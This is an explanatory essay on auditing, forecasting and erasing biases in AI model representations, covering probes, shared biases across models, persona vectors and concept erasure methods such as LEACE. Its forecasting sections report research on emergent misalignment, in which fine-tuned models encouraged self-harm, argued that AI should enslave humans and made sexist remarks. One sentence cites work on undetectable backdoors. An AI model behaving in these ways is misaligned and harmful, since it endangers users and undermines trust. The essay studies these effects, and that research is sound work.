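A probe can also miss a difference because of the shape of the latent space. A linear probe works with straight-line distances, but a model's representations may lie on a curved surface. On the Earth's surface, for example, two cities can be 20,000 kilometres apart, but a straight tunnel between them can never be longer than the Earth's diameter, about 12,700 kilometres. On a strongly curved surface, two groups can therefore be far apart along the surface but close enough in a straight line that random variation makes them overlap for a linear probe.

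In principle, a classifier that followed the surface could do better. But in Hai and Li's simulations on spheres, the random variation went in every direction, and even a method that knew the sphere's exact shape gained almost nothing (0.934 against 0.933 in one case). Their curvature estimates were off by 20 to 30 per cent on surfaces of known shape. They therefore treat curvature in language models as a possible cause of failure whose size they can't measure precisely.

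### False alarms

The same statistics can also make an audit find a bias that isn't there. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random numbers, where a test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. The procedure trains a probe on four-fifths of the texts and tests it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every text has been tested. It repeats this with five random divisions of the texts.

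Treating the five repeats as independent evidence gave a false-alarm rate of 22 to 32 per cent, because the repeats reuse the same texts and so provide much less information than five separate samples. Averaging the repeats and testing the average once lowered the rate to between 6.7 and 11 per cent. This was still too high, because the probes for different parts of the data shared many of their training texts. Assuming a 40 per cent larger standard deviation lowered the rate to between 1.7 and 4.1 per cent, but detecting the same effect then required nearly twice as many texts.

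At false-alarm rates of 6.7 to 11 per cent per test, an audit of 24 combinations of model and attribute would raise at least one false alarm 83 to 95 per cent of the time.

### Demographic information is not yet prejudice

Hai and Li's probes show that a model distinguishes "man" from "woman", which any model must do to translate a sentence or track who "she" refers to. This distinction isn't prejudice, and the model may not use it in a given decision.

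One of their experiments comes closer to measuring a stereotype. They gave a probe trained on sentences with gender markers 160 sentences without any, such as "The person works as a carpenter." The probe rated jobs held mostly by men as more male than jobs held mostly by women, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87 across the six models. The test covered only 16 occupations, but it shows that supposedly neutral sentences can carry gender information. An auditor who counts only explicit markers will then underestimate the signal in a collection of texts, and the formula for the ceiling no longer holds exactly.

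The auditor must also name the attribute in advance. A clean result for gender, race, religion and age does not show whether a model links African masks with politics. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show that this kind of failure can go unnoticed. They created artificial medical records with known causes of unequal treatment and tested a program that diagnoses those causes. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly when they told it which columns stood in for a patient's social group. When they gave it the wrong columns, it recognised none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and it gave no warning.

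### Groups too small to test

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are so small that no disparity could be statistically significant. Suppose a program rejects half of all applicants, including all four members of a small minority. If it treated everyone equally, this would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

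Boisnard's fifteen African masks are a small group too. If he compared them with fifteen European carnival masks, the AUC of a scoring method with no real preference would have a standard deviation of about 0.107. The test would probably miss any difference in which one kind of mask outscored the other in fewer than 68 per cent of pairs.

Outside auditors often can't choose their sample size, because the company they are auditing decides how much data to release. In *Access Denied* (2025), cutting the samples by 70 per cent left only 68 per cent of the estimates within the range that the full data supported. Where the true disparity was small, a reduced sample could suggest a bias against the wrong group. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that test sets in research on higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students, and suggests that low power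 may explain why similar studies disagree about whether a model is biased.

More data can't solve the problem in the worst case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant behaviours that no practical test will detect. However, Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who work only through the labels of training examples can't hide behaviours this well.

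### Biases that every model shares

Comparing models cannot detect a bias they share, however large the sample. If two models both score African masks 0.03 lower than comparable European objects, subtracting one gap from the other gives zero.

This happens with real models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models from eight companies on about 24,000 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B both approved applicants with typically Black names 1.04 percentage points more often than those with typically white names. Comparing the two models' gaps would show no difference, but the paired applications reveal the bias in each model. Applications that differ only in the name should receive the same answer, and this provides the outside standard that Boisnard's method lacks.

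None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, although two of those nine results could have arisen by chance, given the number of tests. The one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Adding it to the comparison would show that the models differ, but not which of them treat applicants equally.

Age bias is even more uniform. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten companies to choose between two applicants for a job. All ten were between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant when the graduation date suggested an age over 45 instead of under 35. Comparing the models only with each other would show that some disfavour older people more than others, but could easily fail to reveal that they all do.

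Bone and colleagues learned more by comparing each model with its earlier version, from before the company trained it to follow instructions. The bias against older applicants grew in eight of the ten models, and in IBM's Granite 4 it went from zero to 10 points. The later versions also agreed more with one another, mainly about applicants' qualifications. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. In the later versions, that share was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model therefore can't count on another company's model to decide differently.

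In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), six Chinese models estimated how common various stereotypes are. All six rated stereotypes about the groups under study as more common than those about comparison groups, by an average of 0.84 points in one model and up to 2.08 in another. Subtracting one model's average from another's can reveal at most 1.24 points of this difference, because the 0.84 points that all six share cancel out.

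### Shared mistakes

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions that have a correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

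Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing models with people is more informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Taking a vote among models doesn't remove errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions, but wrong answers won the vote too often.

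### Are the models' latent spaces converging?

If models increasingly arrange images and words in the same way, comparing the models will reveal less and less. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

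Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because large models can seem alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, some similarity measures give higher scores to representations with more dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

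To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, images no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. But an item's nearest neighbours in one model still overlapped significantly with its nearest neighbours in another.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend. In one family of models, it turned a positive relationship between size and similarity (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They could predict this drop from each model's features, without comparing models. The trend kept its direction when they used a fixed layer instead of the best match. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

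Models may also be similar because they have similar designs. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. Some of the similarity between the untrained models could be the kind of chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe, but none of it can come from training data.

For Boisnard's method, agreement about neighbours matters more than agreement about the whole space. His three models disagree about the African masks, so their neighbourhoods can't be identical. But if all three had placed the masks next to protest posters, his method would have given him no reason to look further.

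## Can such a bias be predicted before it appears?

Such a bias can be predicted to some extent. Researchers can forecast many of the changes that extra training will cause in a language model, sometimes from data in which neither people nor other models can detect anything wrong. But the forecasts are rough, and most cover only traits named in advance. They also require an existing model, whereas Boisnard's emergent bias forms while the latent space is first taking shape.

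### Three meanings of "after the fact"

Boisnard writes that people can detect an emergent bias only "a posteriori", or after the fact. He concedes that they could in principle anticipate it, but at a cost that "exceeds current capacities". His claim could mean that people can find the bias only:

- after training has ended,
- after people have started using the model, or
- after someone has thought to look for it.

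The second reading is the easiest to reject, because auditors can test a model before its release. Boisnard's own method requires only the finished weights. The first reading fails if someone can measure the bias partway through training or forecast it from the data. The third could hold even then, since forecasters usually have to specify what they are forecasting.

One of Boisnard's simpler results shows the difference between the first reading and the third. OpenAI CLIP ranked three of Joseph Kosuth's neon pieces among the four brightest works on an axis from dark to bright, although the photographs show them against black and contain few bright pixels. Boisnard attributes this to the word "neon" in the training captions. If he is right, anyone with the captions could have predicted the result before training by checking which words accompany "neon", but only if they had a reason to think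 of neon signs.

### Persona vectors as predictors

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. Researchers have the model answer the same questions under two instructions, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite. If the question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, for example, the malicious answer is to keep the cash. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't fit the instruction. They average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract:

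v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

They can then score data intended for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a smaller dataset. For each question in the data, they compare the training answer with the answer the model would give already:

score = v · (activation for the training answer − activation for the model's own answer)

Suppose v is (1, 0), the training answer is at (0.9, 0.3) and the model's own answer is at (0.2, 0.5). The score is 0.7, so this example should push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer were already at (0.9, 0.5), the score would be 0 however malicious the training answer was, because the model would have nothing more to learn about the trait.

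Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that this score is a simplified version of an influence function, which estimates how much a training example changes a model's behaviour. To test such scores, they fine-tuned two small language models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again, the models became less malicious. Training on only the highest-scoring examples made the models more malicious than training on the full dataset did. For a dataset of insecure computer code, the malice score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples.

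Persona-vector scores beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable for mathematics problems with wrong solutions, perhaps because a wrong solution doesn't sound malicious. They were also faster, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

The method was also useful on real conversations. Fine-tuning on a full public dataset raised a model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Kowal and colleagues used an even simpler score, which leaves out the model's own answer, to select the safest 5 per cent of the data. The model trained on that selection followed instructions equally well and had a malice score of 0.8.

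*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to pick examples that made a model more or less misaligned after retraining, but couldn't determine what the influential examples had in common. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, yet selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model may not suit another.

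All these scores require a predefined target. For example, to forecast whether a dataset will link African masks with politics, someone must first define that link and find a direction that represents it.

### Forecasts from data that look harmless

A harder test is to predict a bias with no visible source. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used datasets that give a model a preference for a particular animal, place or politician, as in subliminal learning. People and language models had screened out any text that seemed related to the target of the preference.

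The researchers averaged an untuned model's activations over each dataset. They multiplied this average by a number, α, and added it to the model's activations while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The answers served as a forecast of how the model would respond after fine-tuning. These are the results for the language model Qwen3-14B:

| Target | Chosen before fine-tuning | Forecast | Chosen after fine-tuning |
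|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, whereas a real forecaster would have to choose α in advance. In one test with four training examples, raising α from 2 to 3 reduced the forecast for Reagan from 17.6 per cent to zero, because a large α makes the model produce nonsense.

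Even so, GPT-4o detected nothing when given the same data. The panda forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning itself. Current computing resources are therefore more than enough to predict a bias, at least for small fine-tuning runs.

### Following a bias through training

Developers can measure a bias before training ends by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model. They found usable vectors after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The vectors may have formed earlier, but until then the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work.

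The direction for malice reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished chat model's activations brought out the traits.

Some patterns can be detected before training ends, so the first reading is wrong if it means that none can. But a direction for malice isn't itself a bias, and the model's behavior can change a lot later.

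*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through post-training, the later stages that turn it into a chat assistant. Each version wrote stories about people with a given job and education. When the profile didn't state a gender, each stage raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. Except in heavily male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of the characters than of American workers in the same jobs. An auditor who checked only the model before post-training would have underestimated this skew.

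Researchers can also change the data partway through training and observe the effect. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of openly trained language models, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones late in training to reduce gender bias. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the text about AI in models' pretraining data, which affected how often the models misbehaved afterwards. But after fine-tuning on harmful data, all four of its models became broadly misaligned, including those that had behaved best. A forecast based on pretraining data may therefore not hold after the next stage of training.

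### How far can data alone predict?

The best forecasts for a model's first training run come from word counts and theory. In LAION, simple counts account for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in gender bias between words, and researchers can derive some position bias from a network's design before training. But counts don't always work. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tested speech-translation models, which often have to choose a masculine or feminine form for a word, and found that none closely followed the gender more common for that word in the training data.

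Chance also limits any forecast. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because each starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. If the bias scores from Brunet and colleagues' repeated runs roughly follow a bell curve, about 19 runs in 20 would score between 0.90 and 1.38, and we could not predict a particular run's score by inspecting the newspaper articles.

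This puts a ceiling on R-squared. If the average bias varies between datasets with a standard deviation of τ, and between runs on the same dataset with a standard deviation of σ, then the best possible forecast from data alone has

R² = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With σ = 0.12, as in those runs, and τ = 0.24, the ceiling is 0.0576/0.072, or 0.8. If datasets differ only as much as repeated runs do (τ = 0.12), the ceiling falls to 0.5.

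We know less about this variation in large language models, because repeated training is expensive. *Pythia* trained each model once and estimated that 25 runs would cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten at each of five model sizes, and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. That result covers general performance and internal representations. Bias against a small group could still vary between runs even if average performance were stable.

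Fine-tuning causes some drift in a model's preferences. When *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on data with no intended preference, their preferences for particular animals still rose and fell irregularly. Preferences that were stronger at the start tended to fluctuate more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A forecaster therefore has to predict a change larger than this drift.

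### A forecast that failed

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the models encouraged users to harm themselves, argued that AI should enslave humans and made sexist remarks. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

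*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey. The sexism fits Boisnard's description well, because nobody had put it in the training examples and searching the code for opinions about women would have found nothing.

Later work made the effect more predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

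That correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best-performing layer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

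The content of the data was only part of the cause. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its meaning, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the answers with the most upvotes caused some broad misalignment, though those with the most downvotes caused more.

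Predicting emergent misalignment also requires knowing which model will be trained and for how long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared after a model had learned its task, so stopping early avoided it in most cases. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the misalignment brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

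Predicting a model's overall rate of misalignment is also not enough to predict a particular bias. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with the same overall rate misbehave in different ways. For example, one might have become sexist and another dishonest.

### Testing forecasters on thousands of cases

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make such predictions, using more than 5,000 questions. Each question was whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular failing, such as flattery. Seventeen leading models did poorly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

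The researchers did better by splitting the task between an AI agent and a regression. The agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes a model towards the failing and towards misbehaviour in general. The regression combines these ratings with how often the failing appeared in other training runs and how often the model already shows it. It reached an AUC of 0.80 on unseen datasets and unseen models, and these models were all stronger than the ones it had learned from.

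The probabilities themselves were only moderately informative, with an average squared error of 0.134. About 22 per cent of the test cases were positive, so predicting 22 per cent every time would give an error of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, they found no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

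Their method also requires the failing to be named. But the agent's rating of general misbehaviour correlated at 0.79 with the number of failings that later appeared, so it might be usable to predict that something will go wrong, though not what. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

### Forecasting a trait that nobody named

The best evidence against the third reading comes from *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026). They studied preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. A model trained on such pairs learns to write more like the preferred answers, including in ways the dataset's builders never intended.

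The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder over both answers in each pair and grouped features that tend to occur together. They calculated which groups were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. For example, if emojis appeared in 30 per cent of preferred answers and 10 per cent of rejected ones, the researchers would expect the model to use more emojis after training. The calculation covers every group of features, so nobody has to think of emojis beforehand.

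Predicted and actual changes in features across the whole dataset agreed closely, with an R-squared of 0.9. The R-squared was 0.58 for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, partly because some of those prompts make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The method showed that a widely used public dataset rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after training. It also predicted that the model would become more flattering about users' speculative physics theories.

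This was easier than predicting emergent misalignment. Bhalla and colleagues tested the model on prompts from the training dataset, so they did not have to predict sexism from training on code. They also measured the changes with the same features they had used for the forecast, so they would have missed any change those features don't capture.

A similar comparison might work for the African masks. Before training a model like SigLIP, Google could compare the captions of African masks with those of European carnival masks and list the features that differ most. If Boisnard's guess about the captions is right, politics and colonialism should be near the top of the list, even if nobody thought to search for them. Someone would still have to choose which two groups to compare.

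## Can a bias be erased from a trained model's representations?

A bias can be erased from a trained model's representations, within limits. An engineer can alter the model's embeddings so that a linear classifier can't learn a chosen attribute from them, without retraining the model or changing its architecture. Researchers call this concept erasure, and it requires someone to specify what to erase. More flexible classifiers can often still recover the attribute, and if it is correlated with something the model has to predict, erasing it completely limits how accurate the predictions can be.

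### Removing a direction

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings that completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They built a gender direction from the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", and removed it from the embedding of every word that isn't gendered by definition.

For an embedding v and a direction g of length 1, the new embedding is

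v′ = v − (v·g)g.

The product v·g measures how far v extends along g, and the formula subtracts that part of v. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), then v·g = 0.6, so v′ = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8). If g points towards "man", the word's vector had a male component of 0.6 before the subtraction and has no male or female component after it.

Words such as "mother" and "queen" should keep their gender, so Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a list of exceptions. Projection can still remove too much. *OSCaR* (2020) gives the example of "pregnant", whose link to "female" and "mother" can help a program work out whom a pronoun refers to.

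### Gender after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information survives projection. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embeddings, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort them into two clusters without giving it gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

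| Test | Original embeddings | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% |

Projection changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but hardly changes how close it is to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Words that had similar gender associations before projection therefore remain neighbours.

A different training objective did no better overall. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues changed GloVe's loss to concentrate most gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then delete. In those embeddings, the clusters matched gender 85.6 per cent of the time and the classifier was right 96.53 per cent of the time.

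Some of this may reflect subject matter. The male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female ones "breastfeeding", "sew" and "watercolors", so a program that separated sport from home life would also sort the words by gender fairly well. But Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is most likely to work through such words. A program that screens CVs could learn to favor men based on terms that only imply gender.

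### The same effect as unbiased text

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased collection of texts. Their proof uses the table of word co-occurrences that methods such as word2vec compress. They call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries in the table for those two words are equal.

In the simplest case, each entry is the dot product of two embeddings. If "man" is (1, 1) and "woman" is (−1, 1), their difference lies along g. The word at (0.6, 0.8) has an entry of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 with "man" and −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 with "woman". Projection moves the word to (0, 0.8), which makes both entries 0.8. A text with those co-occurrences would have produced the projected embedding directly.

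The proof assumes that the embeddings reproduce the table exactly, which real embeddings don't. It also assumes that a word's embedding as context is a fixed multiple of its ordinary embedding. The proof applies only if the engineer leaves the embeddings at their original lengths and removes every direction spanned by the word pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled the embeddings to length 1 and used only the main direction, so the proof doesn't cover their exact procedure.

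The guarantee is also limited to the listed pairs. A word can be equally close to "man" and "woman" but closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition of "unbiased" text also doesn't limit how often "nurse" occurs with "receptionist", so training on such text could have left the same clusters.

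For word embeddings, the theorem counts against Boisnard's claim that correction requires a new architecture. If projection has the same effect as better data, the old architecture is good enough. The theorem doesn't extend to CLIP, but projection doesn't require a new design there either. Projection multiplies each embedding by a fixed matrix, and CLIP's image encoder already ends with a matrix multiplication, so an engineer could combine the two by changing the weights of that last step.

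### From repeated projection to LEACE

Removing one direction may not be enough, because a new classifier can still predict gender from another. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated both steps until new linear classifiers did little better than guessing.

Repeated projection can destroy a lot of other information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removed 17 dimensions.

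LEACE relies on a theorem about covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let x be one coordinate of the embedding. Then

Cov(x, A) = P(A = 1) × (average x among men − average x overall).

This is zero only if men and women have the same average x. If it is zero for every coordinate, the two groups have the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower average loss than a constant guess.

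The proof works for any convex loss, including the usual ones. With a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is at least as large as the loss at their average score. For a linear classifier, the average score of a group is the score of its average embedding. So replacing every man's embedding with the men's average and every woman's with the women's average can't raise the classifier's average loss. If the two averages are equal, everyone then gets the same score, which is a constant guess.

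Many alterations make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that moves the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. Let c be the list of covariances between the coordinates and the attribute, Σ the table of covariances between coordinates, and μ the average embedding. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

Suppose the average embedding is zero, and both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Suppose also that men and women differ on average only in the first coordinate. The formula then replaces the first coordinate with half the second. It moves (0.6, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.8), whereas projection moves it to (0, 0.8). The 0.4 adds no information about gender because it is simply half of the 0.8. Across all embeddings, the average squared change is 0.75 for LEACE and 1 for projection.

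Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### What a linear guarantee leaves open

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear rules, as an example with four people shows. If two women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying each person's coordinates gives 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so this simple nonlinear rule identifies gender perfectly.

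Even a linear score can treat the groups differently once someone applies a cutoff. Adding the coordinates gives the two women scores of 2 and −2 and both men 0. Both groups average 0, but an employer who interviews everyone who scores above 1 will see one woman and neither man. The theorem limits average loss but not how often each group passes a threshold.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved a stronger result for classifiers that use erased embeddings to make yes-or-no decisions in another task. Suppose half the people are women, and no linear classifier can guess gender from the embeddings with more than 51 per cent accuracy. Then no linear classifier can accept men and women at rates that differ by more than two percentage points. If one did, its decisions could be used to guess gender with more than 51 per cent accuracy.

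This protection disappears when a classifier chooses among several labels. With four jobs, one for each corner of the example, a classifier might label all the women nurses or teachers and all the men engineers or lawyers. Each boundary between two jobs is a straight line, but the predicted job still reveals gender. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies, they could still construct classifiers with four to eight labels that recovered almost all of the gender information. They trained these classifiers to reveal gender, so an ordinary job classifier might leak much less.

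*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on four image models, including CLIP and SigLIP, using celebrity photographs and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. A linear classifier trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. On new images, the groups' averages were no longer exactly equal, so linear classifiers had an average AUC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. An auditor who used only a linear classifier on the images used to fit LEACE would have missed nearly all the remaining information.

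### Erasers that resist nonlinear classifiers

Linear methods leave these gaps, so researchers have tried to make the whole embedding independent of the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described this as a largely open problem.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) made considerable progress with a method that searches for smooth functions of the embedding that covary with the attribute. In the example with four people, the product of the two coordinates is such a function. The method adds up the squares of these covariances. For a suitable family of functions, the total is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. The method then trains a small network to reduce the total in many steps while preserving other information.

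The researchers tested the new method by removing gender from representations of biographies and race from representations of two sets of social-media texts. They then tried to predict the removed attribute with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the accuracy of the most successful one. With a BERT model fine-tuned for each task, accuracy was still 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied. The new method brought accuracy close to chance on all three datasets.

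Removing gender from the biographies made profession predictions only slightly less accurate with embeddings from DeepSeek, a newer language model, as long as the method had access to the profession labels. Accuracy fell more with BERT, and also when the method lacked those labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between removing gender and preserving accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world.

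An erasure method that works against the classifiers researchers tried may still fail against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers guarantees if the erased embedding is independent of the attribute and a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from the erased one and the attribute's value. The guarantees therefore depend on how well training meets these conditions.

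### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Suppose 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are engineers, and everyone else is a nurse. A perfect linear score would be 1 for every engineer and 0 for every nurse, so it would average 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women. After LEACE, every linear score has the same average for men and women, so none can match the perfect score.

One way to equalise them is to add 0.4 to every woman's score. Female engineers then score 1.4 and male engineers 1, so a linear classifier can tell women from men among engineers. The other way is to make the score less informative about jobs. He et al. prove that this choice is unavoidable for every linear score when the attribute and the task are correlated. The proof also covers SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE designed to preserve the covariance between the embedding and the task.

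They measured what is lost by erasing an attribute, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already had treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without.

| | Original embeddings | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
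| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse and still left the tubes fairly easy to detect. He and his colleagues therefore designed a version that equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. The new version raised the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the tubes about as detectable as before, with an AUC of 0.767. It deliberately allows a classifier to infer a tube from the diagnosis. Across the celebrity photographs, where most of the correlations are weak, its advantage wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

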